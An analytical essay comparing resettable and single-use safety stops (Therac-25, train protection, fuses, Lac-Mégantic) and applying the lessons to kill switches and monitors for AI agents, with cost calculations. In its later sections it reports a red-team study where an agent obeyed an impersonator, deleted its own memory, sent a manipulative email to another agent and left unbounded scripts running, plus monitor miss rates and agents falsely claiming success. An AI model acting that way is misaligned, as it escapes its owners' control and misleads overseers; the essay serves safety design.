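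The P key made some of the accidents worse, but it was not their root cause. The second Tyler accident shows that a single exposure could kill. At Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, the machine stopped with no dose on the display, and the operator pressed P once. AECL's preliminary measurements suggested that each exposure under those conditions delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads. The patient may therefore have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86, about half of it because of the reset. He died in April from complications of the overdose.

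In November 1985, after the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation protection bureau had already told AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment. Instead, the company cut the number of retries from five to three. That limit could not have prevented the repeat exposures at Tyler and Yakima, where the operators pressed P only once. In its final correction plan of July 1987, AECL agreed that every interruption related to dose measurement would suspend treatment and that the operator would have to re-enter all the settings. The plan also added hardware to cut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse.

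### A breaker that was out for a reason

On 9 July 2007, the weather radar went blank on a Cessna 310 owned by NASCAR, the American motor-racing organisation, and the pilot noticed a burning smell. The pilot pulled out the radar's circuit breaker, the smell went away, and the flight continued for more than an hour without trouble. Afterwards the pilot left a written report in the cockpit and told the director of maintenance, but nobody examined the radar, put a warning label on the panel or fitted a collar to hold the breaker out.

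Two other pilots took off in the same aircraft the next morning. About ten minutes later they reported smoke in the cockpit, and about two minutes after that they crashed into houses in Sanford, Florida. The crash killed both pilots and three people on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *In-flight Fire, Emergency Descent and Crash in a Residential Area* (2009) that one of the pilots had probably pushed the breaker back in. The pre-start checklist included the item "Circuit Breakers—IN".

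Nobody could confirm this from the wreckage. The Board inferred it from heat damage near the radar's wiring and from the timing, since the aircraft had flown for an hour with the breaker out and then developed a fire within minutes. The Board could not conclusively determine where the fire had started. It listed NASCAR's decision to release the aircraft with a known fault and the pilots' decision to fly it as probable causes, but did not include the reset.

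This case also differs from the others because someone had pulled the breaker by hand; it had not tripped. The reason was on a sheet of paper in a binder. The more experienced pilot had heard about the radar from both the chief pilot and a mechanic, and dismissed it as unimportant. Investigators found no sign that anyone had told the pilot in command, whose left leg was beside the breaker. A software pause flag can fail in the same way if an administrator sets it by hand and the start-up script routinely clears all flags.

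A European safety bulletin (EASA, 2009) describes resets of circuit breakers that had tripped on their own. In October 2006, resetting one started a fire behind the instrument panel of a Cessna F172, which made an emergency landing. In June 2007, the pilot of a Pioneer 300 reset the landing-gear breaker six times. The gear seized partway down, and the nose gear collapsed on landing.

### Train drivers who reset the brake

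Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) automatically applies a train's brakes if it passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Before moving again, the driver must speak to the signaller, who controls the signals and can see which sections of track are occupied. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007) describes an incident in which a driver skipped that call.

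On 18 August 2006, a freight driver at Purley, south of London, stopped too close to his signal to see it and mistook the next platform's green signal for his own. TPWS halted the train 35 metres past the red signal. The train was moving again 52 seconds after passing the signal, because the driver had removed and reinserted the key that activates the cab's controls, a shortcut that cleared the brake in about 30 seconds. The train then ran through points set for a passenger train that had begun to leave the next platform. The passenger train's driver had already seen the danger and braked, and nobody was hurt. The signaller had no direct radio link to the freight driver and stopped him by turning the next signal red, about 1.5 km further on.

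The driver had 36 years' experience and had never passed a red signal before. He could not explain the reset afterwards, but the investigators thought he had probably mistaken the braking for a false trip. He had already had two false trips at Purley, and nobody established why. To prevent another, he had pressed a button minutes earlier that overrides TPWS for up to 60 seconds. He had slept badly, and the signals he could see ahead were green.

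Two other drivers from the same company had reset TPWS and driven on that year. The driver at Newport did not notice the warning light and never considered that TPWS had stopped his train. The driver at Reading realised that he had passed a red signal, but thought he should move the train somewhere safer. The three drivers had quite different reasons for driving on, and a clearer warning light would probably not have stopped the driver at Reading.

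The railway also has figures for how often drivers reset TPWS and continue. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch counted 22 cases between July 2001 and its 2007 report. Drivers had done so after 8% of the latest 50 TPWS interventions at signals. By the end of 2014, the total was 41 cases in 929 interventions, or 4.4%. The train had passed a red signal in all 929, so none of these resets followed a false trip.

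Even so, the risk from trains passing red signals fell by 92% between March 2001 and March 2007, mostly because of TPWS. The industry's safety body, the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), estimated that the remaining risk would have been 13% lower without resets.

### Machine guards in German factories

Factory workers sometimes disable a safety stop in advance so that it never interrupts them. Many industrial machines have guards that cut the power when opened, and a worker can defeat one by bridging its switch or removing it. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), published by HVBG, the federation of German industrial accident insurers, examined how common this was. According to HVBG's successor, DGUV, protective devices were bypassed permanently or temporarily on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, based on reports from about 1,000 safety experts.

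That figure is an estimate by people who visit factories, not a count of machines. In the questionnaire, which DGUV reproduces, respondents gave the percentage of protective devices they believed workers had defeated. The insurers' press release refers instead to machines, and a machine may have several devices. In *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, an article from the insurers' own research institute, Lüken (2006) describes the problem as extensive and says the safety profession was paying too little attention to it.

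A later survey suggests that the problem has persisted. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports that about 840 safety specialists, questioned between 2019 and 2022, estimated that more than a quarter of all machines had been tampered with. They attributed about 10,000 injuries a year to tampering and said that managers mostly tolerated it. The lower share doesn't establish an improvement, because the two groups of respondents may not be comparable. DGUV explains that the organisers recruited participants through trade fairs, seminars and social media.

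Workers mainly bypassed guards to make their work simpler or faster, but according to DGUV, some maintenance jobs are impossible without bypassing one. For example, a technician may need to watch a mechanism move, but opening the cover stops it.

### Why people reset without looking

After repeated false trips, people come to expect more of them, often reasonably. An operator who spent ten minutes investigating each of 40 malfunctions in a day would need nearly seven hours, and on almost every day would find nothing dangerous. Trips that work as intended can also reduce trust. RSSB found that TPWS often braked trains near speed restrictions and at the ends of terminal platforms, as its designers intended, but drivers considered these stops unnecessary and trusted the system less. An AI agent's hourly spending limit could have the same effect if it kept firing on large but legitimate jobs.

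Even without any such history, resetting is usually much quicker than diagnosis:

| Stop | Quick way to continue | Proper way to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 pause | Press one key | Find out what the fault code means and check the patient |
| TPWS brake | Remove and reinsert a key, about 30 seconds | Call the signaller, with the brake held for about a minute |
| Cessna radar breaker | Push it in | Have a mechanic inspect the radar and its wiring |

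After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist had to work through the steps with the operator and practise typing quickly before he could produce "Malfunction 54" at will. An operator with a patient on the table could not have done this. Paperwork can also discourage people from following the proper procedure. Train drivers had to file a written report after each TPWS stop, and RSSB estimated that only about a third of the stops were recorded.

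Unclear messages make the reset look safer than it is. On many trains, the same flashing red light could mean TPWS or an older warning system, and on trains with retrofitted equipment it was often outside the driver's main field of view. "Malfunction 54" could mean either of two opposite faults. In the Cessna, a breaker in the "out" position did not show who had pulled it or why.

Resets are also tempting when the person making them saves time and somebody else bears the risk. The Therac-25's operators avoided delays by resetting the machine, while the overdoses injured patients. The other cases fit this pattern less well. The Cessna's pilots died in the crash, and the freight driver was in the leading cab of his own train. In German factories, the worker who defeats a guard may well be the one who loses a finger, while the employer gains the extra output. This split between benefit and risk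 may therefore do more to explain why managers tolerate resets than why operators make them.

The Therac-25 record points to another cause, confidence that something else will catch the fault. After the Hamilton accident, AECL told hospitals that its repairs had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn three months later, the hospital's physicist ruled out an overdose partly because of that figure.

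### Approving an AI agent's actions

Some AI agents ask for permission so often that approving can also become a habit. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% doesn't show how many approvals were careless. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a user who judged every request correctly would also approve 93%. The British railway's 4.4% is more informative because each of those stops followed a real red signal. A comparable test for agents would mix a few plainly harmful requests with ordinary ones, in a setting where they could do no damage, and count how many of the harmful ones users approved.

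An approval also differs from a reset because the request comes before the action, usually when nothing has gone wrong, whereas the Therac-25 operators were restarting a machine that had just reported a fault. Someone who clicks through routine requests might still stop to look at an alarm. But if the alarm appears in the same window with the same "approve" button, the user may treat it like any other request, much as train drivers struggled to tell two warnings apart when both used the same light.

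To reduce the number of requests, Anthropic built an automatic mode in which another AI model checks actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent can then try a different approach. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the automatic mode stops and hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, the program ends.

Claude Code's counter works like AECL's, but it counts blocked actions, which do no harm because they never happen. Each retry on the Therac-25 could send another beam into the patient, so the machine at Hamilton reached its limit only after five exposures. Claude Code's counter still misses harmful actions that the checking model wrongly allows, just as the Therac-25's detectors missed the overdose. When the automatic mode does stop, the decision returns to a person who may be used to approving actions.

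### Resets that nobody investigated

Accident reports leave out the resets that turned out fine, so they cannot show how dangerous an average reset is. The Tyler centre treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first accident, on a machine that often stopped for no serious reason. Operators there must have pressed P many times without hurting anyone. A rate of one harmful reset in ten thousand may be unacceptable for a radiation beam but acceptable for a delivery-booking agent, and the investigations do not give the actual rate for either.

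At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 used for teaching blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when a new class started, then ran for months without trouble. Frank Borger, a physicist there, began experimenting after he heard about the accidents in Tyler, Texas. Leveson and Turner recount that he traced the failures to students' unusual ways of editing the settings, which set off the same software error that had killed the Tyler patients. The Therac-20's hardware circuits had kept the beam off each time. The stops had happened ever since the centre acquired the machine, and staff had presumably been replacing the fuses and resetting the breakers without knowing the cause.

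Investigators also reconstruct motives knowing how the event ended. The freight driver's belief in a false trip is their best explanation for a decision he could not explain himself. It is also easy to give too much weight to a reset that preceded an accident. Leveson and Turner describe the P key in detail but still call the user interface "really a side issue". They put more emphasis on AECL's failure to follow up reports, its weak software engineering and its decision to remove hardware protection.

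### Better alarms as the alternative

If false trips, poor messages and awkward procedures cause blind resets, the obvious remedy is to fix those problems and keep the stop resettable. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) makes this argument about factory guards. It found tampering on newer machines as well as old ones, often because the machines offered no safe way to set them up or find a fault. It recommends designing machines so that workers have as little reason as possible to defeat the guards.

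British railways took a similar approach. They applied to remove about 40% of the TPWS equipment at speed restrictions, adjusted the trigger speed at the ends of platforms and relaxed the reporting rules for stops that drivers found pointless. RSSB's *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research*, a project from 2007 to 2009, developed cab panels to help drivers work out which system had applied the brakes. An industry working group later found that the improved panel would add very little to the cost of a new train, but that fitting it to existing trains was not reasonably practicable. Alarms for AI agents are easier to change, because a company can usually reword them for every user with one software update.

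The Chicago fuses also support this argument. They blew for years, and the cause stayed hidden until news arrived from Texas, even though fuse makers say that having to replace a device encourages people to look for the fault. The restart at Tyler after the first accident is even stronger evidence. The centre kept the machine out of service for more than two weeks and brought in two sets of engineers, but the fault was still there when the machine went back into use. A single-use stop would have forced the centre to replace something, but even a new Therac-25 would have had the same software.

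Better alarms also have limits. A display can only report what its sensors measure, so operators at Tyler would still have read that the dose was too low, however clearly the alarm was worded. The Reading driver understood the alarm and reset it anyway. For cases like that one, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch recommended a physical change so that drivers could no longer clear TPWS with the key. AECL's final plan similarly required operators to re-enter every setting. Both changes removed the quickest way to reset the stop but kept it resettable.

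## What goes wrong when a stop cannot be undone?

A single-use stop prevents hasty resets by making a reset impossible. Old household fuse boxes are the longest-running example of this approach, and householders found other ways to get the power back after a fuse blew.

### Pennies in the fuse box

Many older North American homes have plug fuses, which screw into a socket like a light bulb. The common "Edison base" kind has the same thread for every rating up to 30 A, so a householder whose 15 A fuse keeps blowing can replace it with a 30 A one. The wire may then carry twice its rated current indefinitely. Putting a penny under the fuse or foil around it removes the protection altogether.

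*Distribution Panels* (Carson, 2018), a guide for home inspectors, calls oversized fuses the most common defect in fuse panels. People fit a larger fuse because the right one keeps blowing, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *CPSC Guide to Home Wiring Hazards*.

In *What Causes Wiring Fires in Residences?*, Smith and McCoskrie analysed 149 home wiring fires that 16 American fire departments investigated in the 1980s. About a third of the homes still had Edison-base fuses, and many of those fuses were too large for their circuits. Investigators found pennies under the fuses in two of the fires. In another fire, a badly spliced junction box ignited a basement ceiling before the 30 A fuse opened. The circuit should have had a 15 A fuse, but even that might not have helped, because a loose connection can overheat at a normal current.

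These figures don't show how many fires the wrong fuses caused. The departments chose which fires to investigate, and every home with fuses was more than 20 years old, so the homes with fuses also had old wiring. Impatience was not always to blame for the wrong fuses. Some houses had early wiring rated for 25 A, so their 25 A fuses were right until later owners extended the wiring with cable rated for 15 A and kept the same fuses. An AI agent's spending limit can become outdated in the same way if its operator connects a new payment tool and forgets to revise the limit.

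The electrical industry responded with the Type S fuse. Its adapter screws permanently into the Edison socket and accepts only fuses of the matching size. According to Holt's *Code Q&A*, the American electrical code now allows Edison-base fuses only as replacements in existing installations that show no sign of tampering or oversized fuses. The code also requires Type S parts to be hard to bridge. According to Littelfuse's *Dual-Element Time-Delay Edison-Base Plug Fuses*, the adapters also keep out fuses that are too small. With Type S, the householder can still replace a blown fuse without finding the fault, but can no longer choose the rating.

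Some householders replaced the fuse with a breaker. Carson describes "mini-breakers", which screw into an Edison socket and have a reset button in the cap. Many jurisdictions forbid them because it is easy to install one with the wrong rating.

Raising an AI agent's shutdown threshold is like fitting a larger fuse. Changing a limit of $5 a minute to $50 means editing one number, and it is no harder to switch the trigger off or set it to log a warning instead of stopping the agent. Unlike a penny in a fuse box, the edit usually leaves a dated record with somebody's name on it, but the record helps only if someone reads it. A rough counterpart to the Type S fuse would be to keep the limit where the team running the agent cannot change it, so that an increase needs approval from someone outside the team.

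That comparison breaks down because the right fuse depends on the thickness of the wire, which stays the same for decades, while the right spending limit for an agent is an estimate and changes with the workload. If nobody can adjust a limit that is too low, the agent will keep stopping for no reason. A tamper-resistant limit therefore needs a legitimate way to raise it, quick enough that people will use it.

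People defeat resettable stops too, as the German factory guards show. Smith and McCoskrie's study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether people defeat fuses more often than breakers. But a single-use stop makes each false trip more disruptive, which gives people more reason to defeat it.

### When stopping does the damage

A working chemical plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction. Perez explains that cutting the power abruptly can set off the runaway reaction or toxic release that the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators and automatic systems shut the plant down in a fixed order. Under American workplace law, even a court that halts work because of an imminent danger must let people carry out the shutdown "in a safe and orderly manner".

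The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 draws a similar distinction. A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power at once, while a category 1 stop uses the controls to bring the machine to rest before cutting the power. Escalators need both kinds. The emergency button stops the steps immediately and can throw riders off their feet, so for ordinary stops the Washington Metro used a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest gradually, within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres).

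One risk of a gentler stop is that people may not realise it is happening. On current British trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, so the train can reach a platform. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw little or no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

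In Quebec in 2013, a correct shutdown led to 47 deaths. On the evening of 5 July, a driver parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The driver set seven hand brakes. The railway required at least nine, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* puts the number needed at between 17 and 26. Railway rules also required a test that the hand brakes alone could hold the train, but the driver left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so the train seemed secure. One locomotive stayed running overnight, and its compressor kept the air brakes charged.

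Later that night, the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as the railway's instructions directed. The fire went out, but the compressor stopped too. The railway had sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives, and nobody started another locomotive. Air leaked from the brakes at about one pound per square inch per minute, too slowly to engage the train's automatic brakes.

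The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* found that the locomotive also had a safety control that could have applied the brakes when the firefighters opened the breakers, but nobody had wired it to do so. The train began to roll just before 1 a.m., reached 65 mph and derailed in the centre of the town.

The shutdown was only one of 18 causes and contributing factors that the Board identified. The firefighters had to stop the engine because its oil was feeding the fire. Stopping it was dangerous because it was also holding the train, which nobody at the scene had recognised. The loss of air supply was still reversible, since starting any of the other four locomotives would have restored it. A shutdown that permanently disabled all five would have removed that remedy.

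Few AI agents are holding back anything as dangerous as an oil train, and cutting off an agent that drafts advertisements is unlikely to hurt anyone. But suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one, and the stop fires after the agent has deleted a record from the old database but before it has written that record to the new one. An immediate cut-off loses the record. The equivalent of a category 1 stop would complete or undo the current transfer, cancel anything waiting, and only then revoke the agent's credentials.

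The agent should not run that sequence itself, because if it caused the fault, tidying up gives it more time to do harm. A short conventional program could do the work under a time limit, after which the power goes off even if the work is unfinished. This is easier for a database, where the steps are known in advance, than for an agent that invents its own methods.

Shutting down an AI agent can stop too little or too much. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to break AI agents that had email accounts, file storage and control of their own virtual servers. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep watch on a file. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete. Halting the model would have left both scripts running, while deleting the server would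 have ended them along with everything else on it.

Broad stops also affect people unconnected to the fault. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and restored global access only on 1 July. Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident, though they accept that an agent that has escaped its operator's control may justify a broader one. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, tells businesses to plan for losing AI tools they depend on, and fallback services can be part of that plan.

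### Tripping the stop on purpose

Anyone who can trigger a stop can take the agent out of service, and if the stop is single-use, the outage lasts until somebody builds a replacement. Shapira and colleagues came close to demonstrating this with an agent called Ash.

A researcher playing the attacker asked Ash for private information about other users on Discord, a chat service. Ash refused. The attacker changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel, but Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused. The attacker then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. It then followed the attacker's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and to reassign administrative access.

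Ash also accepted an order to shut itself down. According to the paper's case summary, it complied, but according to a screenshot caption, it only began to prepare. Several researchers had tried impersonating the owner before anyone succeeded, so the trick was not reliable. Ash committed the file changes to version control, which normally keeps earlier versions, so Chris could probably have recovered the files. A shutdown designed to erase every copy would have made recovery impossible, and an impersonator could have triggered it.

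A different attack on Ash was much easier to undo. Ash had published researchers' names without their consent, and one of the researchers used the mistake to pressure it into larger and larger concessions, until it agreed to leave the server. For more than an hour, Ash kept committing to leave. Then Chris told Ash that the server was its own, and Ash replied, "Understood. I'll stay."

Checking who is giving the order would block the impersonator, but not an attacker who pushes a measurement over its limit without giving any order. In another of the tests, a researcher sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 MB each, and the agent's email server stopped working. An outsider could similarly trip a spending limit by sending the agent large but ordinary-looking jobs.

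Someone can also set off a stop without meaning to. One owner saw two agents replying to each other endlessly, panicked and took down an agent called Flux. There was no endless loop. A user had been stepping in every few messages and prompting the agents to write more. (An agent named Flux took part in later attempts to reproduce the loop, so the loss was evidently not final.)

Agents can also be the attackers. A researcher persuaded the agent Ash to adopt a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could keep editing. The researcher later added a "Security Test Day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down, and Ash sent one of them, Flux, a manipulative email. If shutdowns were permanent, a compromised agent could try to destroy other agents one by one.

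Railways have long dealt with people who trigger emergency stops for fun. Perez cites one British operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes (about 68 hours) of delay, or about 19 minutes per use. If each use had destroyed a part that took four hours to replace, the replacements would have taken 876 hours.

Attackers can target the shutdown system itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown, which interrupted production.

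The best reply to this objection comes from the Triton attack. When a real attack trips the stop, keeping the agent shut down may be the right response, because a resettable stop lets the operator return it to service while the intruder still has access. An attacker who can trip an agent once can usually do it again after each reset, so a resettable stop makes each outage shorter but doesn't prevent the next one.

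The operator can also limit what an attacker gains by giving each customer a separate instance with its own key. A malicious customer who trips the stop then destroys only their own instance. This works less well for an agent with a single shared inbox, where any email can affect service for everyone.

### Testing something that works once

A technician can test a resettable stop by making it fire and then resetting it. Regular tests matter because a safety device is idle most of the time and can break without anyone noticing.

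Suppose an emergency shutdown valve fails silently once in 50 years on average, a failure rate of 0.02 a year, and technicians test it every year. Just after a test, the chance that the valve is broken is close to zero. Just before the next one, it is about 2%. An emergency could come at any point in between, so the average chance that the valve will fail when needed is half of that, or 1%. In general:

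average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

Here λ is the rate of silent failures and T is the time between tests. Monthly tests would lower the figure to about 0.08%, while ten years without a test would raise it to roughly 10%. The formula assumes that λT is small, that the test finds every fault and that technicians repair the valve at once.

A fuse cannot be fully tested without destroying it. An electrician can check that it conducts, which shows that it has not blown, but not that it will blow when it should. Manufacturers therefore test a sample from each batch and infer whether the rest will work.

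If 5% of the fuses in a batch were faulty, 59 tests in a row would all succeed with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A perfect run of 59 therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 successes in 299 trials, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. For a rate below 0.1%, the number rises to 2,995. If one test fails, the tester needs 93 trials instead of 59 to support the 5% claim.

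Testing a single-use device destroys it, so a manufacturer that wants strong evidence about one has to destroy many. The argument for fuses is that they have no moving parts, so little can go wrong with them. Breakers can be tested without being destroyed, but that helps only if someone does the tests, and in the NETA survey many installed breakers no longer performed to specification.

For an AI agent, most of the expense disappears because nothing of value is lost when the stop deletes a copy. The operator can copy the agent into an isolated environment with dummy accounts, fire the stop, confirm that the copy is gone and repeat the test 299 times, perhaps in an afternoon.

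But 299 successes with copies may be weaker evidence than 299 successes with fuses. The calculation assumes independent trials, and identical software in identical conditions may just pass the same test 299 times. If the stop fails only when the agent has a payment in progress, repeating tests that don't include a payment will not reveal the failure. The tester has to vary the workload, when the stop fires and the state of the network.

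The copy's surroundings also differ from the real ones, so a test with a dummy payment service cannot show how long the real service keeps accepting a revoked key. To find out, the operator can issue a spare key for the real service, revoke it and keep trying it until the service rejects it. The spare key cannot be used again, but replacing it takes about a minute.

An agent's model, tools and permissions may also change every week after the test, whereas a fuse stays the same for years apart from ageing. An administrator who tidies up old permissions could remove the stop's authority to revoke keys, and the fault would stay hidden until the stop next fired. The λT/2 formula describes this kind of silent failure, so the operator needs to repeat the tests regularly and after every significant change. The stop does not have to be resettable for this, as long as the operator can practise on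 something that is easy to replace.

### Irreversible, or merely abrupt?

Abruptness and irreversibility are separate properties of a stop. Pulling a server's plug is abrupt, but anyone can plug it back in. An operator could instead let an agent finish its current transfer, cancel its scheduled tasks and then delete it permanently, which would be gentle but irreversible. One way to tell which property caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have been smaller if someone could have cleared the stop a few minutes later.

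A reset button would make no difference in a runaway reaction or when a rider is thrown off an escalator, because the damage comes in the first moments. These cases count against any abrupt stop, and the remedy is a controlled sequence. Lac-Mégantic is a mixed case. The shutdown was dangerous because it removed the air supply without replacing it, which a resettable stop can do just as easily. But there was time to correct the problem, and a stop that could not be undone would have prevented anyone from doing so.

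Deliberate tripping counts more directly against irreversibility. An attacker can use any automatic stop to interrupt the service, but a single-use stop turns a short interruption into a long one. Defeated fuses are partly an objection to irreversibility. People bypass any device that keeps interrupting them, but paying for each replacement gives them another reason to do it. The testing objection applies only to irreversible stops, and it is serious for hardware but mostly answerable for software.

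A nominally reversible stop can still have permanent effects. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Conversely, permanently deleting an agent barely disrupts its operator's work if an adequate replacement can be running in ten minutes. If the replacement takes four days, every false trip or prank interrupts service for four days, and the people who depend on the agent will start looking for ways to bypass the trigger.

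## When is it worth resetting after an alarm that may be false?

An operator rarely knows whether the alarm that stopped an agent was real. Restarting a faulty agent may do a lot of harm, while leaving a sound one stopped loses the work it would have done. The better choice depends on how likely a fault is and how the possible harm compares with the lost work.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an agent that pays invoices, and a real fault occurs in 1 session out of 1,000. The automatic trigger fires in 90% of the faulty sessions and in 1% of the sound ones.

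### How likely is it that a trip is real?

Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are faulty, and the trigger fires in 90 of them. The other 99,900 are sound, and 1% of those, or 999, also trip. That makes 1,089 trips, of which 90 are real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly, with q as the probability that a trip is real:

q = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.083

About eleven trips in twelve are false, even though the trigger seems accurate, because fault-free sessions outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1. An operator who treats every trip as false will usually be right.

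### What each choice costs

Let D be the cost of keeping a sound agent stopped, and L the harm from restarting a faulty one. For the invoice agent, D might be $2,000, the cost of having staff pay the bills by hand until a replacement is ready. L covers only the harm after the restart, because restarting doesn't affect the wrong payments made earlier. L may be small if the trigger would soon fire again.

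L also varies with what the agent can do. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, ranks the need for monitoring by the stakes of an agent's actions, how reversible they are, and what tools and memory the agent has. By that measure, L is low for an agent that writes summaries and high for one that transfers money or deletes records.

A blind reset costs qL on average, and leaving the agent stopped costs (1 − q)D. The blind reset is therefore cheaper only if

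L < D × (1 − q)/q = 11.1D

or about $22,000 for the invoice agent. Now suppose L is 50D, or $100,000, and that the operator has another option: an inspection that costs 0.2D, finds 90% of real faults and clears every sound agent.

| Choice after a trip | Cost if the trip was false | Average cost if the fault is real | Average over all trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind reset | 0 | 50D | 4.13D |
| Permanent stop | D | 0 | 0.92D |
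| Inspect, then reset if nothing is found | 0.2D | 5.2D | 0.61D |

Inspection is the best option, but only by a small margin, and the result depends on the quality of the inspection. If it finds a share c of real faults, the average cost is 0.2D + 4.13D × (1 − c), which is below the permanent stop's 0.92D only when c is above about 83%. Wrongly rejecting sound agents matters less, because the inspection could reject almost a third of them and still match the permanent stop's average cost.

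If a 90% inspection is available, a blind reset is the best choice only when L is below 2.7D. Inspection is best when L is between 2.7D and about 87D, and the agent should stay stopped when L is higher.

The 0.92D figure for a permanent stop applies if nobody replaces the stopped agent with an identical one. If someone does and the fault carries over, the loss is 4.13D, as with any other blind reset, plus the cost of the replacement.

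### When somebody else bears the harm

Suppose the operator loses the full D while the agent is stopped but bears only a tenth of L, because the rest falls on suppliers and customers. A blind reset then costs the operator 0.41D and a permanent stop costs it 0.92D, so the operator will prefer to reset blind, even though that choice costs everyone together 4.13D.

If the 0.2D inspection is available, even this operator does better by inspecting, at 0.24D. The operator is again tempted to skip it if they bear less than about a twentieth of L, or if a deadline raises their personal burden of inspecting above 0.37D. Inspection therefore corrects some of the bad incentive, but only while it puts little burden on the person who has to do it.

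### Measured error rates

Real monitors for AI agents tend to be noisier than the trigger in the example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the AI model that checks the programming agent's actions wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The miss rate is only a rough estimate because it is based on about nine missed actions.

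Both figures are per action, but the example counts sessions. If the errors are independent, a session with 25 checked actions has nearly a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, and a session with 100 has a 33% chance. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), though some of those blocks were presumably correct. Anthropic doesn't end a session at the first block, because stopping at every false positive would be a serious problem for long tasks.

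In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested detectors that judge a whole run, looking for silent failures, in which an agent leaves its task unfinished but reports no error. Their combined detector caught 63% of failures when set to flag 10% of good runs. They calculate that if 1% of runs fail, only 6% of flagged runs will be real failures. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

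*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for runs in which the agent wrongly claims success. When the detector flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the runs with false claims, and half of its flags were false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules fired on about 70% of successful attacks and on 29.3% of harmless runs.

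The same arithmetic applies to all of these detectors, although they detect different things and most of the failures are less serious than a runaway payment agent. The last column below and the 5% in the second row are calculated.

| Monitor | Faulty runs caught | Sound runs flagged | Chance a flag is real if 1 run in 1,000 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative trigger | 90% | 1% | 8.3% |
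| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | 72% | About 5% | 1.3% |
| Naagarajan and Streif | 63% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Rules cited in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* | 70% | 29% | 0.2% |

With monitors this noisy, the permanent stop becomes the worst choice. At Naagarajan and Streif's rates, with L still at 50D, it causes a loss of 0.99D per trip, compared with 0.31D for a blind reset and 0.23D for an inspection.

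A stricter trigger reverses this. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that detects agents stuck in loops. At its strictest setting, it raised no false alarms in the test but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2% of failures and 86.4% of its alarms were correct, though that share of correct alarms would be lower wherever failures are rarer than in the test data. The paper recommends the strict setting for automatic interventions and the loose one for alerting a person. A permanent stop does little harm when nearly every trip is real, but a trigger that strict misses almost nine in ten failures. For nine in ten trips to be real at the same 90% catch rate, the trigger in the example could fire in only 1 of every 10,000 sound sessions.

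The assumed fault rate may also be too high. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests. That is fewer than 1 alert per 10,000 runs, although the count leaves out anything the monitor missed. If real faults occurred in 1 in 10,000 sessions and nothing else changed, q would fall from 8.3% to 0.9%.

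### Can an inspection catch 83% of faults?

A person glancing at a screen probably can't catch enough faults to make a reset worthwhile. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An inspection that found 13.6% of faults would cost 3.77D per trip, only slightly less than a blind reset and four times as much as a permanent stop.

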